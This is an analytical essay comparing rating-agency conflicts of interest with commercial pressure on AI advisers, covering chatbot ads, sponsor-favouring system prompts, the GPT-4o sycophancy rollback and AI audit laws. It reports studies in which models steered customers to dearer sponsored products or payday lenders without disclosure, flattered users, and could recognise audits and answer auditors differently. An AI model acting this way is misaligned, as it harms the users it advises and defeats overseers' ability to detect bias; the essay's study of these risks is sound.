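Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but not the repeat measurements, so its system is weaker than the one that worked in the experiment. Officials were still only reviewing the auditors' paperwork in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Ratings would be even harder to police, because inspectors can measure a chimney's smoke again, while reviewing a mortgage bond again produces only another opinion until borrowers start to default.

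### Fees in advance and ratings in the open

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with Moody's, S&P and Fitch that issuers of structured finance would pay an agency before its initial analysis, regardless of the rating it then suggested. For example, an agency that would previously have earned $100,000 for a AAA rating and nothing for a BBB rating that the issuer rejected would now earn the same amount in either case.

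Issuers could still shop for ratings. At $100,000 per agency, an issuer could consult three for $300,000 and publish the most generous rating. In the earlier example of a $1 billion mortgage pool, a slightly larger AAA tranche saved $2 million a year in interest, so the fees would do little to discourage shopping. Bolton and colleagues add that the agreement allowed further payments later, and that an agency could still please an issuer to win its next deal.

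In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies stop lying and issuers stop shopping for ratings if issuers pay in advance and agencies must publish every rating. But an agency that has already collected its fee has no reason to work hard on the rating. If accuracy depends on the effort put into each security, the agency does as little as possible, and issuers, knowing this, stop hiring it. Bolton and colleagues therefore want regulators to set minimum standards for the analysis. The problem is smaller if accuracy depends mostly on models that an agency builds before it takes on clients.

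A disclosure rule is also easy to get around. A banker can ask an analyst informally what grade a deal might get and not apply for a rating if the answer is bad, so there is no rating to disclose.

The Cuomo agreement was a poor test of this. It reportedly ran for three years, but the market for new mortgage deals had already collapsed when it began, so there were few ratings for it to improve. The SEC also made agencies publish their track records, but the three largest agencies still dominated the market. This suggests that issuers did not use the records to find the most accurate agency, which they had little reason to do because they were not paying for accuracy.

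### Lawsuits and lower ratings

American courts had mostly treated ratings as opinions, protected like other free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make rating agencies easier to sue. The agencies responded by withdrawing their ratings from new asset-backed securities, which froze that market, and the SEC postponed enforcement indefinitely (Piccolo and Shapiro 2022, *Credit Ratings and Market Information*). The agencies could block the rule by withholding ratings because investors depended on them.

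The threat of liability seems to have changed corporate ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave lower ratings after the Act and issued more warnings about companies that did not go on to default. Investors also learned less from downgrades, and the researchers found no sign that ratings had become more accurate.

Agencies may have become too pessimistic because rating a bond too high costs them more than rating it too low. Investors who lose money on a highly rated bond may sue, but nobody sues over a junk bond that pays in full. Suppose a default after a good rating costs an agency 40, and a needlessly low rating costs it 2 in lost goodwill. The agency should then give a good rating whenever it thinks the chance of default is below 4.8 per cent, the point at which the two expected costs are equal. If the law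 raises the cost of a default to 80, that cut-off falls to 2.4 per cent. A company with a 3 per cent chance of default would then drop to a low rating, even though the agency has learned nothing new about it.

Low ratings then carry less information. If 20 companies rated as junk each have a 10 per cent chance of default, and the agency adds 20 companies that each have a 3 per cent chance, the group's expected default rate falls to 6.5 per cent. Investors can no longer tell from the rating which companies are weak and which the agency downgraded to protect itself.

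Fear of losing their reputation can also make agencies rate more harshly, even without lawsuits. Dimitrov and colleagues drew on a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser who might look biased gives advice that goes against the suspected bias. Investors in 2010 suspected agencies of favouring issuers, so a harsh rating made an agency look independent even if the rating was wrong. The results were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and where the reputations of Moody's and S&P were presumably more valuable. Liability alone would not obviously produce that pattern, because the law was the same in every industry.

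Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the business cycle did not explain the change. But the Act covered all the agencies at once, soon after the worst scandal in their history, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the public anger that produced it.

### Market prices as a check on ratings

A rating mistake usually becomes apparent only when a bond defaults, and most overrated bonds never default. Traders can expose the mistake sooner, which may be why ratings predicted defaults better for companies with actively traded credit default swaps.

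In the first example of the honesty condition, if market prices raised the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.5, the adviser would refuse gains of up to 22.5 instead of 9. In Piccolo and Shapiro's model of this effect, an agency works harder on its ratings when informed traders are likely to reveal its errors.

Accurate ratings also give traders less reason to do research, because traders profit from research only when a bond's price is wrong. If stricter liability improved ratings, traders would do less research and the market would become a weaker check on ratings, which would cancel some of the improvement. Making trading more transparent avoids this problem, at least when ratings are not accurate enough initially.

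A rule of that kind has had measurable benefits. From 2002, an American reporting system called TRACE made the prices of corporate bond trades public. Piccolo and Shapiro cite Badoer and Demiroglu's finding that downgrades by S&P and other agencies then predicted default better and followed changes in credit spreads more closely. They also cite a study of India, where companies without listed shares had ratings that were higher and less informative about later defaults. This is weaker evidence, because unlisted companies differ from listed ones in many other ways.

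Prices can expose a rating error only if traders know something that the agency has missed or concealed. Before 2008, mortgage bond prices mostly followed the ratings, so they could not correct the ratings' errors. In Piccolo and Shapiro's model, an agency also does less research when traders do little research themselves, which leaves investors with the least information in the markets where they most need it.

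## How commercial pressure reaches the advice of AI systems

Rating agencies decided in the 1970s to charge issuers, and the companies behind AI advisers are now making similar choices about who pays. Often one company, the provider, trains the model and sells access to it, while another, the deployer, builds it into its own service, such as a travel site's booking assistant. OpenAI is both provider and deployer of ChatGPT. Commercial pressure can affect the advice through advertisements and sales commissions, a deployer's instructions to favour certain products, training that rewards answers users like, and a model's bias towards its own maker.

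### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier objected to the idea, saying it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI says the ads generate revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

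The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI matches each ad to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. The company labels each ad, separates it from the answer, and keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it will always offer a paid plan without ads. If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers' influence is limited to the labelled ads, where users can see it. But users can't easily check this, because they never see the answer ChatGPT would have given if OpenAI had no advertisers. They could ask the free and paid plans the same questions, but any difference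 might come from the plans using different models.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads. It gave no figures, and trust would also hold up if ads influenced the answers without users noticing. Tillman's survey of bond investors had the same weakness. OpenAI has also brought in two outside firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026), their work helps advertisers understand where their ads appear. That protects the advertisers' brands but doesn't test whether the answers are independent.

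Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has ruled out advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* says users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and advertisers will not influence the answers. The company earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions. It argues that even separate, labelled ads give a company a reason to keep people chatting longer, and that advertising incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on advertising. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to draw this contrast. It also leaves open the possibility of changing its mind, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

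Its prediction about expansion is hard to judge so soon. OpenAI's ads still carry labels, but in September it began testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company's plan to let businesses reach users "in more native ways". *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where to put ads in AI answers, describes how an ad inside the answer may read smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one, which gives a company that wants both smooth answers and ad revenue a reason to make the label less prominent.

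In May 2025, Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop computers (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, lets American users buy products directly through its service. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which surveys the companies' official documents, classes this shopping feature as unsponsored product discovery. The paper identifies no publicly documented service that openly auctions space inside the text of its answers.

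A sales commission would put more pressure on an AI system's advice than a labelled ad does, because the company would earn it only if the user bought something. Suppose a travel site earns 10 per cent on a $1,350 ticket and nothing on a comparable one at $600. If it recommends the more expensive ticket and the customer buys it, the site earns $135 and the customer pays $750 more than necessary.

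### When the deployer tells the model what to favour

A deployer controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that users normally don't see. A sentence there can make the model's advice favour a sponsor in every conversation.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on an imaginary flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. In the first experiment, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsors at random so that a model's existing bias for or against an airline would not affect the result.

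Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and every model mentioned a sponsored flight in some of its replies. The last two columns of the table cover these replies, averaged across customers and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
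|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus promoted sponsors least but almost never disclosed them, so a model that promotes sponsors less won't necessarily disclose them more. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. The bias lay in what the model recommended and left out, so a customer who checked the facts in a reply would have found nothing wrong.

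Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose messages suggested they were well off (64 per cent of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent). Every client of a stock analyst gets the same report, so clients can discuss it with each other. Two customers of a booking assistant might get different recommendations, and neither would have reason to be suspicious.

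Some models also recommended products likely to harm the customer. Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit", and had a customer in serious financial trouble ask for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1 per cent of replies, while every other model in this test did so in at least 60 per cent. But no model did best in every test. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, Claude 4.5 Opus in a quarter of its replies solved it and then mentioned a sponsored study service, while GPT-5.1 never did.

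Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average. They mentioned payday lenders to the distressed customer in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The payday lender counts came from a keyword search, which would also count warnings against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and put the error rate below 2 per cent, but even if they found no errors, a sample that small could not rule out a rate of up to about 10 per cent.

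The flight figures depend heavily on how researchers classify a reply. Maier and colleagues had three AI models grade the same 1,000 replies, and the share counted as recommending the sponsor was 47, 65 or 71 per cent, depending on the grader. One of the graders was also among the ten models being tested. In an early attempt, they also found that models hid the sponsorship only 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in Wu and colleagues' study. The grader had been reading the model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, as well as the reply the customer would see. The evidence that instructions sway many models is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single percentage.

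In 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A human adviser has more reason to mislead a client when the commission is larger, but the model doesn't collect it. The deployer weighs the gain when it decides what to put in the system prompt.

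Telling models to put the customer first did not reliably undo the bias toward sponsors. The instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 per cent in Maier and colleagues' test. In Wu and colleagues' test, similar instructions made GPT-5.1 recommend sponsors more often in most cases, and the researchers did not establish why.

Customers did better by adding an instruction of their own. When the customer told the model to make a neutral comparison table first and then pick the cheapest acceptable flight, the average rate across the ten downloadable models fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4 per cent, so the table may have contributed little. Both instructions relied on the cheaper flight being in the list that the model received, so a deployer could defeat them by leaving it out.

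These results all come from simulated customers and invented system prompts. They show what many models would do if a deployer gave them such instructions, but they do not measure how often real deployers do so.

### Whether shoppers notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect on people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of real titles, using either a search page or a chat assistant built on one of five recent models. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader.

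Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
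| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no reliable difference by itself. When the models were instructed to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and fewer than a quarter of them reported noticing any bias. The five models did not differ reliably. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats to the unsponsored ones. Conversations with more of those caveats ended more often in a sponsored choice, although this correlation can't show that the caveats caused the choice.

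Warnings and labels lowered the persuasion rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of around 12 points, but even that would have left about half the participants choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, so this comparison is less reliable than the others. Labels of this kind work best when an ad is separate from the advice, as OpenAI says its ads are.

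Hidden persuasion may not be the most attractive option for a deployer, although Salvi and colleagues consider it the most worrying case. Compared with open persuasion, it produced about 60 per cent fewer extra sponsored choices and lowered the detection score by a little under half.

Participants could also take $1 instead of their book. When the researchers told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from around 35 per cent, in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion. Roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book changed their minds. In the search group, the change was small and could have been chance. The experiment covered a single session in an artificial shop with cheap goods, so it can't show whether people would stop using an assistant that had steered them.

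### Flattery and the withdrawal of GPT-4o's update

Training can bias an assistant's advice even if no advertiser or deployer asks for it. Providers train models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. If users' approval counts towards the score, the model can learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. The provider may gain at first, because people tend to return to a service they enjoy.

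Training that rewards user approval can produce flattery even if nobody intends it. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total score and quality the rest, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.63. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

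Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

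The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users quickly noticed the excessive flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

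In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, treat such faults as a reason to block the launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can't check the company's account of the causes against the training records.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although its own trial had suggested that users liked it. That speed is good evidence that public complaints can discipline an AI provider. But the fault was easy to spot because it was extreme and appeared overnight in a product that people used every day. A model that became slightly more flattering with each update might have won the same approval without causing an outcry. Issuers who rewarded a rating agency for leniency knew it was lenient, but a user who presses thumbs-up on a flattering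 answer may think it is good advice.

### A model's preference for its own maker

A company that carries no advertising still gains when its AI assistant recommends the company's own products. Anthropic writes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" when someone asks it to compare mortgages or running shoes. That claim is more plausible for shoes than for AI subscriptions, which Anthropic sells, as do OpenAI and Google. An assistant could come to favor its maker because of a deliberate instruction, or because its training material describes the maker's products more fully or favorably than those of rivals.

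The experiments with flights and books do not test for this, because the researchers chose at random which airlines and books were sponsored. It could even have affected their results. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade replies from both OpenAI's and competitors' models, so any favouritism by the grader would have distorted the comparison. Maier and colleagues used three graders, but this is only a partial check because OpenAI made all three.

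Michaely and Womack's comparison of underwriters' analysts with other analysts suggests a better test. Researchers could ask models from several companies which assistant suits a given task. If one company's model recommended that company's assistant 60 per cent of the time, and the other companies' models recommended it 35 per cent of the time, the 25-point gap might reflect either bias or better knowledge of the product. Michaely and Womack could tell which explanation was right for shares by looking at later returns, but researchers studying AI products would have to find out how well each product had served the people who followed the advice.

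## Whether AI advisers meet the conditions for reputational discipline

Reputation restrains an adviser only if people discover its bad advice, blame the right company and take their business elsewhere. AI advisers are easier to test than rating agencies, and many of their users pay for the service themselves. But the companies that sell AI advisers control most of the evidence about how the advisers behave, and the first laws on AI audits mostly deal with other dangers.

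### Finding a bias that no user can see

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a product in 50 per cent of relevant conversations, and in 55 per cent once the manufacturer becomes a sponsor. Someone who asked 20 times would see the product, on average, 10 times without the sponsorship and 11 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over a million such conversations, the sponsor would gain about 50,000 extra recommendations.

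An auditor could find this bias by putting 2,000 questions to the sponsored assistant and 2,000 to a version without the sponsorship. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.55 × 0.45/2,000 + 0.50 × 0.50/2,000) = 0.0158

The gap of 0.05 is about 3.2 standard errors. An unbiased assistant would produce a gap that large in about one audit in 650. An auditor who reported every gap above the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would catch this bias 89 per cent of the time. In the first example of the honesty condition, increasing the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.89 would raise the largest gain the adviser refuses from 9 to 40.

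An auditor can ask an AI system the same question thousands of times, changing one detail. Nobody could test a rating agency this way, because it rates a bond only once. This difference is the best reason to expect reputational discipline to work better for AI advisers than it did for rating agencies.

But the auditor needs the unsponsored version. Without it, a rate of 55 per cent does not prove bias, because the product may deserve it. Comparing the assistant with another company's would not prove bias either, since two unbiased models can give different answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on outsiders' access to AI models. Developers decide who may examine their models and how closely, and many rigorous audits require more than a model's answers. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

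A company could also make the bias harder to find by making it smaller or limiting it to certain customers. Detecting a gap of one percentage point as reliably would require asking each version 50,000 questions. In the flight-booking experiments, some models favoured sponsors more often when the customer seemed wealthy. If an assistant favoured sponsors only for such customers, an auditor posing as an average customer might miss it.

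### Blame shared between two companies

A deployer that wants its assistant to favour a sponsor usually has to write the instruction down, so an investigator who obtained the system prompt would have evidence as clear as the Merrill Lynch e-mails. When a fault is obvious, users can blame the right company without such evidence, as they did within days of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

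Less obvious cases are harder for reputation to discipline. AI systems make unintentional errors, so a company can explain away a bad recommendation as one of them, much as the opportunist in Benabou and Laroque's model could. If the bias comes from training, there may be no instruction to find as evidence. A customer who overpays for a flight may also not know which company's model the travel site uses. The site can blame the model, and the model's provider can blame the site's instructions.

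### Company names last longer than models

A provider such as OpenAI or Google can't easily abandon its name, but it regularly replaces its models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' performance, for roughly twelve months. No later model has matched that, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder based on Epoch AI's data, reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

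People can keep using a model after it loses the lead, so these figures don't show how long they rely on its advice. But a customer who always uses the strongest model will often have switched several times before learning whether the first one gave good mortgage advice.

How much users can learn about a new model from its predecessor's record depends on how much the company's conduct carries over. Suppose that at each replacement there is an 80 per cent chance that the new model is as honest or dishonest as the old one, and that users otherwise put the chance that it is honest at 50 per cent. Users who are 90 per cent sure that the current model is honest should then be 82 per cent sure about the next one, and only 63 per cent sure about the fifth successor. A bad record also becomes less informative with each replacement. If users put the chance that the current model is honest at 10 per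 cent, they should put it at 37 per cent for the fifth successor.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator's finding should apply only to a particular version in a particular service, and never to a developer or brand, because a system's performance changes with its configuration and use. This is sensible advice for evaluators, but if customers followed it too, a bad result would do little damage to the provider's other business.

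Fang and Yasuda found that stock analysts' personal reputations restrained conflicts of interest, whereas the bank's reputation alone did not. An AI model has no career to lose, and users seldom know who trained it or wrote its instructions. Reputational discipline of AI advisers therefore depends mainly on the company's reputation, the kind that worked less well at the banks.

### Whether misled users control the income

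Like the investors who once bought John Moody's ratings, a user who pays for a subscription can stop paying if the advice turns out to be biased. Free users also have some power, because the company loses advertising income when they leave. Since the lead changes often among AI companies, a dissatisfied user can usually find a good alternative. On this condition, AI companies compare well with rating agencies under the issuer-pays model.

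The link is weaker when a deployer stands between the provider and the user. A travel site pays for the model, and its customers may not know the provider's name. An employer may choose an assistant for thousands of staff who can't cancel it.

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing company, to certify their goods, an arrangement that resembles the issuer-pays model. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they want serious tests. He doubts that it would work for advanced AI, since an AI system might attack a company that had never bought it. Biased advice, however, mostly harms the person who asked for it, so in that respect it is more like a faulty toaster than a cyberattack, although a buyer is much more likely to notice an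 electric shock than a slightly worse recommendation.

### Growth, displacement and subscription income

A growing market gives an honest adviser more to lose. If the profit of the adviser in the first example grows by 5 per cent a period, its future business is worth about 182 instead of 100, and it refuses gains of up to 16.4 instead of 9.

But a growing market can still be risky for each company in it. If a rival also has a 20 per cent chance before each period of permanently displacing the adviser, however honest it has been, the adviser's future business is worth only about 33, and it refuses gains from dishonesty only up to 3. Rapid changes in market leadership help customers punish a dishonest company, but they could therefore also make honesty less valuable.

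Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's distinction between a boom and lasting growth also applies to AI companies. A company that expects its income to keep rising has reason to protect its reputation, while one that expects investment to dry up or prices to collapse has reason to earn what it can now. These expectations probably differ between companies, and outsiders can't observe them, so growth alone is not good evidence of honest advice.

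Subscription income could protect honesty in the same way as income from simple ratings does in Mathis and colleagues' model. Suppose a company earns 10 a period, including 2 from sponsored recommendations, and could earn an extra 3 by biasing them. If exposure would cost it half of its whole business, it would refuse any gain below 9, so it refuses the 3. If subscribers would not react, only the fifth of its business that depends on sponsors is at risk, so the threshold falls to 1.8 and the company biases its recommendations.

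Subscribers to OpenAI's ad-free plans might well not react to a scandal over sponsored answers, since they could think it doesn't affect them. Some free users might even respond by buying an ad-free plan from OpenAI.

### Customers who want a pliable model

Deployers can reward a provider for leniency, as large issuers could reward a rating agency. A shop earns more if its assistant steers customers towards sponsored goods, and the shop can tell within days whether a model does this well. When researchers rank models publicly by how readily they promote sponsors, the ranking helps customers be wary of those models, but shops can also use it to decide which one to buy.

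The best counterargument is that most providers sell to many deployers. A provider with thousands of deployers loses little if forbidding hidden promotion offends one of them. Some deployers, such as banks that customers could sue over bad advice, may prefer a model that refuses it. The risk of hidden promotion is greater if a few large shops or search services come to supply most of a provider's income.

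Users can also be lenient. A user who approves of a flattering answer may both reward it and be harmed by it, unlike an issuer that receives an inflated rating.

### Test results that companies choose

Users mostly see a model's record through published test results, which companies can select. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

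This works like rating shopping, and the bias grows with the number of versions. On average, the highest of ten unbiased scores is 1.54 standard deviations too high. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, voters should prefer a model with a 100-point lead in about 64 per cent of decisive comparisons. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that submitting more versions could raise a company's ranking even when the models were identical.

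Companies have an innocent reason to test several versions, because they want to release their best one. Some of the gain may therefore reflect real quality. The result with identical models shows that luck also contributes, and collecting new votes on the released version would remove that part. But even an accurate score would measure only which answers people liked, which is a poor guide to whether the advice was honest.

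Outside evaluators sometimes publish bad news. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It gave unpublished material to METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published a second review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but advised readers to rely on the original. This is better than in structured finance, where an issuer could keep an unwelcome rating secret. However, METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the unpublished material, and a company that expected a bad review could decide not to ask for one.

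### Models that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the assistant answers the auditor as it would any other customer. Suppose the assistant in the shopping example recognises 80 per cent of the auditor's questions as tests and answers those without bias. The measured gap then falls from 5 percentage points to 1, about 0.6 standard errors, and the auditor detects the bias only about one time in ten. If the assistant recognises every test, asking more questions won't help, because none of the answers will show the bias.

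Training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. A model rewarded for looking honest to a grader may learn to look honest without being honest. *All Science Papers*, a list of work by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, describes a July 2026 study of whether models have become better behaved or just better at doing what they think the grader rewards. The study found that the training that companies use in practice increased this kind of reward-seeking. It did not test commercial recommendations, so it is a reason for concern about audits of advice but does not show how large the problem is.

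A deployer can deceive auditors without a clever model by giving those it recognizes a system prompt that mentions no sponsors. To counter this, auditors could use ordinary customer accounts or examine a random sample of real conversations with personal details removed. The unannounced repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment served a similar purpose.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Professional auditors could do much of this testing, but they would have reputations and paying clients of their own. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers. California followed in September with two laws that CIO Dive describes as a framework for outside evaluation. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. SB 813 lets organisations qualify as official verifiers, but according to Kalkar and colleagues it doesn't require any company to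 use one.

The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the Illinois law, and on the text of the California law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The law sets up no system for assigning one |
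| What does it say about payment? | Payment can't depend on the result | Reasonable fees don't count as a conflict of interest |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the developer follows its own plan for catastrophic risks | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who must receive the report? | State officials get a redacted copy, and the public gets that and a summary | The audited company |

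The Illinois rule on payment resembles New York's 2008 agreement with the rating agencies. It removes the reward for a favourable result this year, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has reason to please the client. The developer must publish a redacted report even if the findings are bad, so it can't suppress an audit. But it could still ask several auditors about their methods and hire the one that seems easiest to satisfy.

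Auditors would also have few clients, because the Illinois requirement applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. Each client would represent a large share of an auditor's future work, so auditors would have more reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

California's law restricts job offers as well as fees. A person can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, but may accept one once the audit is over. An earlier version of the bill would have required a 12-month wait. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia's study of rating analysts who favoured their future employers suggests the wait would have been useful.

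AI companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quoted unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already worked with decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

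Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, since an evaluator who works inside one company could carry its secrets to another. But readers may need the same information to judge a risk. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of one outside report on an attack by AI agents and removed unpublished data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control Instead of Safety"), which summarises the Reuters story. The researchers said their main findings had survived.

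### Audits that leave out biased advice

Neither law requires auditors to look for commercial bias. An Illinois audit concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime committed without human supervision, or a model's escape from control. If an assistant led ten million customers to overpay by $150 each, their $1.5 billion loss would almost certainly fall outside the definition. A California audit would cover biased advice only if another state law required controls against it.

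Under the Illinois law, the auditor also checks a developer against standards the developer wrote. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, because it requires companies to disclose what they do and leaves others to judge whether that is good enough. A company could pass by promising little, but the check can still be useful. An auditor who only compared a rating agency's practice with its published rules could have discovered the looser AAA standard that Griffin and Tang found.

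A company could use the same approach for advice. If it promised that sponsors never affect its answers, an auditor with access to both versions of the assistant could test that promise with a few thousand questions.

### Other ways to pay for audits

Several writers want to keep AI developers from choosing their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues compare the current arrangement to the issuer-pays model and propose a common fund, financed by compulsory fees from companies. An independent administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completed work, whatever they find. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more faults, which should discourage false alarms. An oversight body would review some evaluations at random.

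This is close to the platform-pays model for ratings and shares its main weakness, which is that someone has to judge the evaluators' work. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary standards and institutions don't yet exist. They belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a professional interest in more funding for it.

Weil would instead require AI developers to buy liability insurance and have the insurers assess them. An insurer has to pay the claims if it underestimates a risk, and may lose the client to a cheaper rival if it overestimates it. An auditor who misses a problem loses only some reputation, which Weil thinks is too little to offset the pressure to be lenient. He accepts that insurance works poorly for extreme catastrophes, because the damage would exceed what any insurer could pay.

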